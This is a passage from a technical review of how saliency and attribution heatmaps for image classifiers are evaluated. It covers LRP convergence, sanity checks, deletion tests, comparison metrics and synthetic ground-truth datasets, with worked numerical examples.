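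Negative shares can prevent convergence. If each unit passes 200% of its relevance to one unit below and −100% to the other, five layers turn (1, 0) into (122, −121) and (0, 1) into (−121, 122). The maps for cat and dog are now nearly opposite, but their values are enormous. Sixt and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when LRP rules with large enough weights on both signs stopped converging but gave rather noisy maps. DeepLIFT, which measures differences from a reference input, avoided convergence by letting positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

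The fault went largely unnoticed, they suggest, because people tend to blame the network for a strange map, and because standard image collections show one object per picture. If the picture contains only a cat, a map that doesn't differ between the cat and dog classes still highlights the cat. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, add that such maps also look good because they are partly copies of the input image. Their proof shows that in a random network with one very wide hidden layer, rules that filter out negative terms approximately reproduce the input. ReLU switches off the units whose weights point away from the image, and adding up the remaining weights with positive factors gives something close to the image.

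Yona and Greenfeld's reply does not remove this fault. Training changes the early layers as well as the late ones, so guided backpropagation can give different maps for trained and untrained networks even if its maps don't depend on the top layers of either. Newer methods also have this problem. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps of an LRP variant called SplitLRP kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 after the weights in the last three layers of VGG-16 were randomized.

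### The defence of LRP

Several of LRP's developers have defended it. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) blurred the regions each method ranked highest and tracked the network's output. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient methods on this test, although the randomisation test had ranked the gradient methods higher.

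Binder and colleagues conclude that the randomisation test can show whether randomising affects an explanation at all, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. One reason is that a method that returned new random numbers every time would get an excellent score while explaining nothing, because its maps before and after randomising would show almost no similarity. The other reason is that randomising the top layers leaves the lower layers unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no network built on them can use it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomising. Strongly active units are also likely to remain influential under random weights.

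That is a good argument against using similarity scores to rank methods. It doesn't account for the cat and dog maps, which came from one trained network with no random weights. Blurring the highest-ranked regions doesn't test for this problem either if the picture contains a single object and the experiment explains only one class.

Whether two maps count as similar also depends on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), randomizing all the weights of a medical image network left its built-in maps with a cosine similarity of 0.963 to the originals. But the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values have a high cosine similarity almost automatically, and they probably look alike for the same reason.

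### What this means for the stroke maps

The consequences for the stroke study depend on which LRP rule Tjoa and colleagues used, which their paper leaves unclear.

If they applied the positive-only rule to their networks, the later layers may have had little influence on the heatmaps. The U-Net complicates this, because its skip connections carry relevance around the deepest layers, and the starting relevance already marks where the predicted lesion is. Sixt and colleagues did not study such networks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

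The large negative area in patient 4's raw map suggests that they ran the version with negative weights, since the positive-only rule shouldn't normally produce negative relevance. For networks made of ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling, that version is equivalent to input times gradient. Its map still depends on the later layers, but it is also multiplied by the scan. If the background around the brain was zero, even random weights could produce a brain-shaped map.

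In both cases, a filtered map that fills the brain is weak evidence that the filter recovered something the network had learned. Applying the same filter to a map from an untrained U-Net would be an easy check. If the filtered map also fills the brain, the shape comes from the scan, the architecture or the filter.

### When looks and accuracy diverge

An accurate map can also look wrong. In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) compared 13 attribution methods on artificial images of shapes on textured backgrounds, for which they knew the correct attribution. They trained a network to nearly perfect accuracy on each of three collections of these images.

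The table shows two of the collections. One has the same striped background in every image, and the other uses 5,640 textures. "Distance" measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the answer, so 0 is perfect. "Overlap" compares the maps position by position, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Distance, stripes | Overlap, stripes | Distance, varied | Overlap, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
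| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.027 | 0.249 | 0.025 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.394 | 0.015 |

Measured by distance from the ground truth, the plain gradient was far more accurate than Grad-CAM, although Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe the maps from gradient and backpropagation methods as noisier. Noise lowers the overlap score, which penalises small values in places that should be empty. On the striped images, Grad-CAM had a better overlap score than the gradient. SmoothGrad, which is meant to remove noise, did badly on both measures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the noisy copies it makes of each image no longer resembled the images the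 network had learned from.

Guided backpropagation had the best distance score on all three collections, tying with LRP on one, even though it had failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Both results can be true because the correct answer here is the shapes themselves, so a method can score well by reproducing objects. Guided backpropagation can't have been detecting only edges, since it would then have marked the stripes too, but the early layers may be enough to separate shapes from texture. The comparison doesn't test whether a map changes with the class it is supposed to explain.

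People's ratings are an unreliable guide even to plausibility. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked 200 online workers to rate Grad-CAM maps of cats and dogs from 1 to 10. The ratings had a correlation of 0.43 with masks that combined the areas other people had marked as important, so agreement with the masks accounts for only about 18% of the variation. The correlation with plain outlines of the animals was 0.27.

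No participant rated any map below 3, although some maps matched the masks very poorly, mainly in pictures with several animals where the map marked only one. Participants rated LIME's blocky maps lower than Grad-CAM's smooth ones, and their ratings of the two followed different patterns. They were also harsher on maps that missed part of the animal than on maps that extended into the background. If other viewers share this bias, a filter that spreads relevance widely, as the clamp did in the stroke maps, will tend to look like an improvement even when it isn't.

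### The usual alternative to looking

Most researchers who don't trust visual inspection use deletion tests. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied how much the outcome of these tests depends on what replaces the deleted parts of the image, using a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or no lesion.

They tried patches filled with black, white or the scan's minimum intensity. They also tried attention masking, which leaves the image unchanged but excludes the patch from the network's computation. The table gives average confidence during deletion for some of the methods they tested; lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout combines a transformer's attention weights across layers with gradients, and HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM.

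| Ranking of patches | Black | White | Minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random ranking does about as well as any method and slightly better than HiResCAM. The patches were far darker than anything in the scans, so the network probably failed as soon as the first ones appeared, wherever they were. The scores fit this explanation, since a network that gives the same answer to every image would average one third across the three classes. With attention masking, the random ranking is clearly the worst.

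The order of the top two methods depends on what replaces the deleted parts of the image, though their confidence intervals overlap. It also depends on how much of the deletion is scored. Under attention masking, the two tie over the full deletion, but Gradient Attention Rollout leads (0.110 against 0.117) over the first 30%.

Poolpol and colleagues recommend attention masking because it removes a patch completely and separates the methods better. Better separation doesn't prove that the order of the methods is correct, and they had no ground truth to check it against. They tested one network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. Still, a deletion score is hard to interpret unless the replacement method is reported with it, and the comparison should always include a random ranking.

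The scores also did not match how the maps looked. In a malignant case, all the class-specific maps marked the lesion, yet the methods' deletion scores differed substantially. Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout had similar scores, but their maps for a scan without a lesion looked noticeably different.

### What inspection is good for

Looking at heatmaps can still expose some faults. A grid that appears at the same place in unrelated images suggests an artefact of the architecture. If the maps for "cat" and "dog" are the same while the network gives the two classes different scores, the method isn't explaining the choice between them. Such comparisons work better than looking at a single map, provided the colours distinguish positive from negative values, but they can't certify that a map is correct.

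Inspection also matters because people will use the maps by looking at them, and even a faithful map can mislead them if they misread it. Chaszczewicz points out that even a perfect metric would not show whether the conclusions people draw from a map help them with their task.

Visual inspection is best used to suggest what to test. Tjoa and Guan mention a photograph labelled "bison" in which the wire netting has high attribution values, and they count this among the inexplicable parts of heatmaps that a ground truth might improve. But the network may have learned to associate netting with bison from photographs of bison behind fences, in which case the heatmap would be correct. Erasing the netting and running the network again would show whether the "bison" score depends on it.

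## Scoring a heatmap against a reference map

Comparing a heatmap with a reference map requires a formula that turns two pictures into one number. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on evaluating explanations, sorted the measures in them into 41 groups, and saw no consensus on which to use. The choice of formula can change which heatmap scores best, even when people agree on the reference map.

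An image of 4 by 4 pixels is enough to show this. Four of the pixels form the true region. Map A marks one true pixel and nothing else, map B marks all 16 pixels, and map C marks two true pixels and two false ones. Within each map, all marked pixels have equal weight.

### Counting pixels

If $T$ is the set of true pixels and $M$ the set of marked ones, the three simplest scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|T|}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap T|}{|M \cup T|}.$$

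Precision is the share of marked pixels that are true, so true pixels that the map missed don't affect it. The maps score 1, 1/4 and 1/2, and A scores highest. Recall is the share of true pixels that the map marked, so false marks don't affect it. The inclusivity coefficient from the stroke study is a recall measure. The maps' recall scores are 1/4, 1 and 1/2, and B scores highest.

Intersection over union (IoU) counts both kinds of error but doesn't distinguish between them. A and B both score 1/4, although A marks too little and B too much, and C scores highest at 1/3. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) object in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that IoU favours maps that cover the whole object, even though a network may need only part of it. If the network in the example used only the pixel that A marks, A would be exactly right and still score 1/4.

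All three scores also ignore how strongly a pixel is marked. Real heatmaps have continuous values, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a pixel counts as marked.

The pointing game needs no threshold. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, look only at the highest value in the map and count a hit if it lies on the object. Tjoa and Guan (2020), in *Quantifying Explainability of Saliency Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, call this "extremely loose". The 15-pixel tolerance that Zhang and colleagues added around each object, to be fair to coarse maps, makes it looser still by turning a 20 by 20 pixel object into a 50 by 50 pixel target. Always pointing at the centre of the picture scored 69.5% on one standard photo collection.

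### Using the values

Other scores use the heatmap's values $e_i$, which must not be negative. Relevance mass is the share of the total that falls inside the true region:

$$\text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in T} e_i}{\sum_i e_i}.$$

It ignores how the relevance is spread within the region, so A scores a perfect 1. Arras and colleagues pair it with rank accuracy, the share of the k highest-valued pixels that fall inside the true region, where k is the number of pixels in that region. Rank accuracy uses only the order of the values, so it is less sensitive to a few extreme pixels.

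Cosine similarity treats the two maps as long vectors and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(e, g) = \frac{\sum_i e_i g_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}},$$

where $g$ is the reference map. It ignores the overall scale of both maps. If every pixel is either marked or not, it equals the square root of precision times recall. That product is 1/4 for all three maps, so they tie at 0.5.

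The remaining scores come from research on human gaze, where a "saliency map" predicts where people will look in a picture. Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues (2016), in *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?*, compare eight of them. For two of these, both maps are first scaled so that their values add up to 1. The similarity score SIM adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how badly the heatmap approximates the reference as a probability distribution:

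$$\text{SIM} = \sum_i \min(e_i, g_i), \qquad \text{KL} = \sum_i g_i \log \frac{g_i}{e_i + \varepsilon}.$$

SIM is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps without overlap. It doesn't account for distance, so relevance one pixel outside the region lowers the score as much as relevance in the far corner. KL is 0 for identical maps, and higher values are worse. Pixels where the reference is zero contribute nothing to the sum, so false relevance affects KL only by leaving less for the true pixels, wherever it lies.

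KL is highly sensitive to missed pixels. If a true pixel has a heatmap value of zero, only the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the score finite. Bylinskii and colleagues took the actual gaze maps for 300 photographs and set a random quarter of the above-average pixels to zero. KL rose from 0 to 2.55, worse than the 2.09 for a uniform grey map. This is a problem for sparse heatmaps, whose scores may depend mostly on $\varepsilon$.

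The area under the ROC curve (AUC) uses every possible threshold. At each one, the true positive rate is the share of true pixels above the threshold, and the false positive rate is the share of "negative" pixels above it. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second. The area under it is the probability that a random true pixel has a higher value than a random negative one, with ties counting half. In the AUC-Borji variant, the negatives are a random sample of pixels from the whole image.

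AUC depends only on the order of the values, and faint false relevance hardly affects it. Sampling negatives at random also lowers the score when the true region is large. In the 4-by-4 image, a quarter of the sampled negatives are true pixels on average, so even a perfect map scores only 0.875.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) uses SIM, KL and AUC-Borji to score heatmaps. Its printed formula for AUC multiplies the true and false positive rates and integrates over the threshold, presumably by mistake. Taken literally, the formula would give map B a perfect score if the map were scaled to a maximum of 1, because both rates would be 1 at every threshold.

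The full results for the three maps are below. For the pointing game and rank accuracy, ties are broken at random and the scores are averaged. KL uses $\varepsilon = 2.2 \times 10^{-16}$, as in the MIT Saliency Benchmark for gaze prediction.

| Score | A (one true pixel) | B (everything) | C (half right) | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | A |
| Recall | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | B |
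| IoU | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.33 | C |
| Pointing game | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | A |
| Relevance mass | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | A |
| Rank accuracy | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.5 | C |
| Cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | tie |
| SIM | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | C |
| KL (lower is better) | 25.6 | 1.4 | 17.3 | B |
| AUC-Borji | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.63 | C |

Each map scores best on at least two metrics. B scores best on recall and KL even though it contains no information. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.01 lowers the KL scores of A and C to 2.1 and 1.6 without any change to the maps.

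Unlike these scores, the earth mover's distance measures how far misplaced relevance is from the true region. It is the least effort needed to turn one map into the other, counting both how much relevance is moved and how far. But Bylinskii and colleagues found that when the reference has several separate peaks, it favours a map that marks the empty space between them over one that marks some of them correctly.

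### The same reversal with real heatmaps

Zhang and colleagues' own methods show how much this can matter. Excitation backprop passes relevance only through positive weights, much like the positive-only LRP rule. Its contrastive version subtracts the "not an elephant" map from the "elephant" map, leaving mainly the parts that distinguish elephants from other things.

They scored both versions in the pointing game and in a box test. For the box test, they thresholded each map, drew the tightest box around what remained, and counted an error if its IoU with the true box was below 0.5. All results below are for GoogLeNet, but the two tests used different photo collections.

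| Method | Pointing game, hits | Box test, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1% | 57.0% |
| Class activation map | 80.8% | 48.1% |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Gradient | 79.3% | 41.6% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 57.8% |

The contrastive version scores best on the pointing test but almost worst on the box test. Zhang and colleagues explain that it usually highlights only the most distinctive part of an object. Despite its low box score, it may well be the better map for someone who wants to know what separates an elephant from a zebra.

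### The five-band score

Tjoa and Guan wanted a score that separates the distinctive part of an object from the rest of it. Their reference maps, for artificial images of cells, have the value 0.9 on features that distinguish one class from another, 0.4 on the rest of the cell ("localisation"), and 0 on the background. To compare a heatmap with this, they sort its values $h$ into five bands using two thresholds, $t_1 < t_2$:

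| Heatmap value | Band | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $h > t_2$ | 2 | discriminating feature |
| $t_1 < h \le t_2$ | 1 | localisation |
| $-t_1 < h \le t_1$ | 0 | background |
| $-t_2 < h \le -t_1$ | −1 | weak evidence against the class |
| $h \le -t_2$ | −2 | strong evidence against the class |

A cell pixel is a true positive only if the heatmap puts it in exactly the right band. A cell pixel in band 0 is a false negative. A background pixel in a nonzero band is a false positive, as is a cell pixel in the wrong nonzero band. Read literally, the paper's definition also counts a missed cell pixel as a false positive. The reference maps contain no negative values, so a pixel in a negative band is always an error. Precision and recall follow from these counts as usual.

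Suppose one of the four true pixels in the 4-by-4 image is a discriminating feature and the other three are localisation pixels. A map that puts all four in band 2 has one hit, three false positives and no false negatives, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 1/4.

Any single pair of thresholds would be arbitrary, so Tjoa and Guan use 56 pairs. They start at $t_1 = 0.3$ and $t_2 = 0.5$ and lower both in steps of 0.005, down to 0.025 and 0.225. For each image, they report the average precision and recall over all pairs, and the best value of each. The best precision and the best recall can come from different pairs, so there may be no pair that achieves both.

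Even a perfect heatmap doesn't get a perfect average score. Tjoa and Guan divide every heatmap by its largest absolute value before sorting it, so an exact copy of the reference has the values 1 and 0.44 instead of 0.9 and 0.4. The value 0.44 lies in the localisation band for only the first 12 threshold pairs, then moves up into band 2. In the 4-by-4 example, the copy's average recall is still 1, but its average precision is only 0.41. Low average precision in their results is therefore partly due to the scoring.

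### What happens before the scoring

A heatmap for a colour image has three values per pixel, one per colour channel, but most scores need a single value. Tjoa and Guan add the three. If a pixel has relevance 3 in red, −2 in green and −1 in blue, the sum is 0 and the pixel is treated as irrelevant. They saw values partly cancel in this way for a cell with a red border, where Guided Grad-CAM gave positive values in the red channel and negative ones in green and blue.

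Taking absolute values avoids the cancellation, so the same pixel gets 6. Tjoa and Guan note that this would clearly raise the recall of DeepLIFT, which marked some of the correct areas with negative values. But taking absolute values also erases the difference between evidence for a class and evidence against it. Relevance mass can't use negative values, because 3 inside the region and −2 outside would give a "share" of 3/(3 − 2) = 3.

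Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to combine the channels, so they tried ten ways and reported the best for each method and score. For relevance mass, versions that square the values did best. If a true pixel has the value 3 and three false pixels each have the value 1, the mass is 3/6 = 0.5. Squaring raises it to 9/12 = 0.75 by increasing the contrast, without changing the order of the pixels or explaining the network any better. Choosing the best version also requires the reference map, which users don't ordinarily have, so the reported scores are closer to a best case than to what a user should expect.

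Dividing by the maximum is risky when a map contains a spike. If the earlier exact copy of the reference gains a single false background pixel with the value 9, division makes the spike 1, the discriminating pixel 0.1 and the localisation pixels 0.04. The discriminating pixel never reaches band 2, and the localisation pixels reach band 1 for only the last four threshold pairs. Average recall falls from 1 to 0.07, although the other 15 pixels keep their correct proportions. Relevance mass falls to 0.19, but rank accuracy falls only to 0.75.

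Clamping can fix this. In a separate run, Tjoa and Guan limited the normalised values to ±0.1, divided by the maximum again and used higher thresholds. In the example, this brings average recall back up to 0.89 because the spike is false, but it also ties the false pixel with the discriminating one. On their real heatmaps, clamping changed precision and recall, "though not necessarily better".

Blurring a heatmap also affects its score. Zhang and colleagues blurred the gradient and LRP maps before the pointing game, which slightly improved those maps' results. SIM is especially sensitive to blur. In a test by Bylinskii and colleagues, a map with its peak in exactly the right place got the top score only when its blur matched that of the reference.

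*Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* shows how large the combined effect of such choices can be.

A 2017 comparison of gaze-prediction models turns each model's output into several maps, each suited to a different score. DeepGaze II gets a SIM of 0.68 with the map made for SIM, but only 0.46 with the map made for AUC. AIM, the weakest of the six models on SIM, gets 0.56 with its own SIM map. Comparing AIM's SIM map with DeepGaze II's AUC map would therefore wrongly rank AIM higher on SIM.

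The choice of images also affects the result. One question in the benchmark by Arras and colleagues asks for the colour of a rubber ball. The ball is yellow, but the network answered "brown", apparently because it based its answer on a nearby brown cylinder. The reference map marks only the ball, so every method they tested scored a relevance mass of 0, even though those that highlighted the cylinder were probably right about what the network used. For this reason, Arras and colleagues score only correct predictions. An online catalogue of evaluation methods by the German research centre DFKI repeats the advice that predictions should also be confident.

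## Reference maps from images built with known features

Every score in the previous section needs a reference map, which photographs lack, so researchers often generate the images instead. A program draws an object that determines the label, puts it on a background unrelated to the label, and saves the object's pixels as the reference map. Researchers then train a network until it classifies nearly all the images correctly, and compare its heatmaps with the saved maps. They reason that such an accurate network must have found the object, because nothing else in the image predicts the label.

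### Ten classes of synthetic cells

Tjoa and Guan built a dataset of this kind from drawings of cells. It has ten classes:

| Classes | Cell | What distinguishes them |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | round, with a border | empty inside, a bar, or a plus sign |
| 3, 4, 5 | rectangular | the main colour of the border |
| 6, 7, 8 | round, with tails | one, three or eight tails |
| 9 | none | no cell in the image |

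Each class appears on three types of background, and random noise distorts the shapes. The program assembles each cell from parts, so it knows which part every pixel belongs to. For a plain round cell with radius $r$ and border thickness $t$, it computes each pixel's distance $d$ from the centre, adds some noise, and sets the reference value to

$$h_0 = \begin{cases} 0.9 & \text{if } r - t \le d \le r \quad \text{(border)} \\ 0.4 & \text{if } d < r - t \quad \text{(inside)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

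Tjoa and Guan acknowledge that separating a cell's distinguishing features from the rest of it depends on human judgement, and that there may be no single correct way to do so.

They used 6,400 images for training and 1,600 each for validation and final evaluation. They started from pretrained versions of three architectures and trained five copies of each. Average accuracy was 98.6% for VGG, 98.0% for AlexNet and 95.1% for ResNet34.

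They then tested eight attribution methods: the plain gradient, input times gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT, two methods based on SHAP, and deconvolution, an older method that passes only positive values backwards. They did not test LRP itself, but input times gradient is equivalent to it in some networks.

Recall on the five-band score was low for most combinations of method and network. Most maps left the inside of the cell blank, and the parts they marked were full of gaps. The plain gradient on AlexNet had the highest recall. Its maps surrounded the cell with a halo of high values, which covered much of the correct region but also some of the background. Many other maps, such as those from Guided Grad-CAM on VGG, traced only the edges of the cell's border, sometimes faintly.

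Deconvolution covered the images with a regular grid of spots. Some spots fell on the cell, giving the method fairly high recall, but its precision was low. Its ROC curve looked the best of the eight because its recall rose fastest relative to false positives. Tjoa and Guan call this misleading, since the grid had produced many false positives from the start. Similar grids appeared in the maps for images without a cell.

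ResNet34 produced the sparsest maps and AlexNet the densest. To test whether depth explained the difference, the researchers added between one and eight convolutional layers to AlexNet and retrained it, but precision and recall showed no clear trend. The maps also varied within a class. For example, DeepLIFT on VGG gave maps of quite different quality for two correctly classified cells with eight tails.

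### Clamping against a known answer

The clamping run described in the previous section tested an amplitude filter against a reference map, which the stroke study could not do. Clamping changed the scores most for AlexNet and VGG but did not consistently improve them. If large values were generally errors, clamping should have helped most methods.

Tjoa and Guan's clamping run is a weak test of the stroke filters because it clamped only the finished map, whereas the stroke study filtered LRP relevance at every layer. The clamping run also used higher score thresholds, which may account for some of the change.

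Another problem is that they clamped the three colour channels before adding them up. Suppose a pixel on a red border has the values 0.5, −0.1 and −0.1 for red, green and blue. Adding these first gives 0.3, which correctly counts in favour of the class. Clamping first changes them to 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, which add up to −0.1, so the pixel counts against the class.

### Changing the rule the network has to learn

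In the cell images, one object determines the label. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, a benchmark in which the rule is more complicated. Its images are black squares of 64 by 64 pixels with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box and a small box. The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives 12 combinations.

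They trained networks on seven different labelling rules. In the two simple rules, the label depends only on the letter or only on whether the large box is present. The other five involve several objects. Under one, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. Under another, the label depends on the small box when the large box is present and on the letter when it isn't.

They also checked what each network had learned. Two combinations can differ in a single object, so comparing the network's predictions for the two shows whether that object matters. Each network correctly classified at least 90% of new images, and usually all of them, in every combination it had to learn.

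They tested 15 attribution methods and variants, mainly on relevance mass, and counted a score above 0.5 as a success. Under the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. One version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every combination that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects.

Under the complex rules, the average was mostly below half. The only method that succeeded in all such combinations for any complex rule was a version of LRP, on the rule that requires both boxes. Integrated gradients, one of the better methods overall, highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user could not have told from its maps which rule the network was following.

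SMERF found that the methods failed when a network's prediction depended on a combination of objects. Most methods did well when the network relied on something unexpected, such as only the box in a task that was supposed to be about letters. Even under the simple rules, part of the attribution moved to irrelevant objects when more of them were in the image.

Scores were also lower for complex rules than for simple ones with AlexNet, VGG16 and adversarially trained networks. Replacing the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums lowered the scores further.

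Some of the misplaced attribution may be faithful, because the check used predicted labels, whereas attribution methods explain a score. For example, if adding a letter lowers the network's score for the correct class from 0.99 to 0.90, the label stays the same and the letter counts as irrelevant, but a faithful heatmap should give it some relevance. Comparing scores between combinations would show how often this happened. This effect seems unlikely to explain the worst cases, in which most of the attribution on objects went to the wrong ones.

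### Shapes on Where's Waldo backgrounds

Domeniconi and colleagues used a synthetic dataset mainly to find out which evaluation metrics to trust when no reference map is available. Each image shows a filled or empty circle, square or triangle, giving six classes. The shapes vary randomly in colour, size, rotation and position, and some are very small. The backgrounds come from the crowded scenes of the *Where's Waldo?* picture books and have the same distribution in every class, so they can't predict the class. The test images use different backgrounds from the training images, and all four networks still reached about 99% accuracy.

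They also used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to test whether a map with no information in it could score well on a metric. Average Drop multiplies the image by the heatmap and measures how far the class probability falls, where a smaller fall is better. A map of ones leaves the image unchanged, so it gets a perfect score. ADCC is meant to prevent this. It has the same formula as ARCC, except that 1 minus the Average Drop replaces the ROAD score.

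A map of ones has a complexity of 1, so its ADCC score is zero. But another trivial map does well. It is 0.5 everywhere, except for one pixel set to 0 and another set to 1. Multiplying by this map only darkens the image, and a network can often still recognise the object. If the probability doesn't fall, the Average Drop is 0. The complexity is about 0.5, and the coherency is 1 because the map is the same for every image. ADCC is then $3/(1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75$. On the photographs, this map's Average Drop and ADCC scores were comparable to those of real attribution methods.

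The same map gets a low ARCC score. Nearly all its pixels are tied, so removing the highest-ranked ones has about the same effect as removing the lowest-ranked ones, and ROAD is close to zero. With a ROAD score of 0.02, ARCC is $3/(1 + 2 + 50) \approx 0.06$. All three trivial maps in the experiment, including one made of random values, scored low on both ROAD and ARCC.

For the shapes, they ran ten attribution methods on the four networks and treated each map's cosine similarity to the reference as its true quality. Of the metrics they compared with this quality, ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. Average Drop also came last on FunnyBirds, a set of artificial birds that has its own quality score based partly on removing body parts. ARCC and ROAD were practically tied on that set.

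ARCC's lead on the shapes may owe something to the choice of cosine similarity. Suppose a shape covers 5% of the image, and a heatmap has the value 1 on the shape and 0.5 everywhere else. The map ranks every pixel correctly, but its cosine similarity to the reference is only

$$\frac{0.05}{\sqrt{0.05}\,\sqrt{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.25}} \approx 0.42.$$

ROAD gives this map the same score as a perfect one because the order of the pixels is the same. ARCC gives it a lower score because of the bright background, much as cosine similarity does. ARCC and cosine similarity may therefore agree partly because both reward dark backgrounds, which would also explain why the lead disappeared on FunnyBirds. The case against Average Drop is stronger, since it came last on both datasets and gave the trivial maps high scores.

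### When a network uses only part of the shape

High accuracy doesn't prove that a network uses every planted pixel, or only those pixels. If a heatmap disagrees with the reference map, the attribution method may be inaccurate, or the network may not have learned what the designers intended. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) calls this uncertainty the blame problem.

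The cells with eight tails are a good example. No other class has more than three, so a network can recognise this class from any four tails. Suppose it uses four tails and ignores the others, while the reference marks all eight. For simplicity, the tails are the same size and the rest of the cell doesn't count. Here are the scores for a map of the four tails the network uses and for a map of all eight:

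| Score | Four tails (correct) | Eight tails (incorrect) |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 1 |
| Relevance mass | 1 | 1 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 1 |

The incorrect map gets a perfect score on all five measures, and the correct one loses on three of them.

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network that behaves this way on two images, one per class. The first image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the second had a round object in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network classified both images correctly, even when only the objects near the edge were visible. When only the central objects were visible, it classified one of the two correctly.

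They concluded that the network ignored the centre. The test shows only that the central objects were not enough by themselves, and they might still have contributed to the score. The network was also trained on only two images, so it had little need to learn more than one difference between them. The experiment shows that a network can be accurate without using the planted features as intended, but not how often this happens with thousands of varied images.

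*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found that a published benchmark could give a bad score to a heatmap that was right about the network. The benchmark's images show dogs and birds on backgrounds that always match the animal. Its designers had found that a network could classify the images from the background alone, so they treated the background as the region a heatmap should mark. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the same data and found that it was also highly accurate when only the animal was visible, so a heatmap that marked the animal could also have been right.

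Akhavan Rahnama gives a similar example with two numerical features. In the program that generated the data, one feature was irrelevant for a certain cluster of points, but the trained network's nearest decision boundary used that feature to separate the cluster from its neighbours. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues likewise object to references for tabular data that designers define independently of the model. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (2023) adds that an animal classifier may rely more on a face than on a tail, or learn quirks of the training images.

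The attribution methods may not have done as badly on the synthetic cells as their low recall suggests. A network that distinguishes rectangular cells by the colour of their border needs only a piece of the border and may not need the inside at all, so the heatmaps may be partly correct to leave out the rest. This weakens Tjoa and Guan's argument that if an accurate network yields poor heatmaps, the methods are at fault. Deconvolution's grid is harder to explain this way, since it appeared across unrelated images.

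### How designers defend their references

Domeniconi and colleagues argue that identical backgrounds and 99% accuracy make it reasonable to assume that the network's decision regions match the reference. Their design prevents a network from using the background as a shortcut to the class, but it could still recognise a square by its corners, and it might use the background in other ways, such as to cancel noise.

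Another approach is to use a task in which every pixel matters. In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), the network has to decide whether circles or squares cover more of the image. The paper considers the comparison with the reference fair only if the network is nearly perfect, and accepts that some mismatch will always remain because the network only approximates the rule. It also notes that the answer is often obvious. A network that measured only half of each shape would get those images right, so the fairness of the comparison depends on the network's accuracy when the two areas are nearly equal.

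In *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) compute each image's label from the number of shapes of each kind it contains and a weight for each kind. They argue that a network that has learned to predict the labels must also have learned the weights, and that the weights are therefore the correct explanation.

Their own classification task is a counterexample. The label is 1 if

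$$1 \cdot n_1 - 0.5 \cdot n_2 \ge 0,$$

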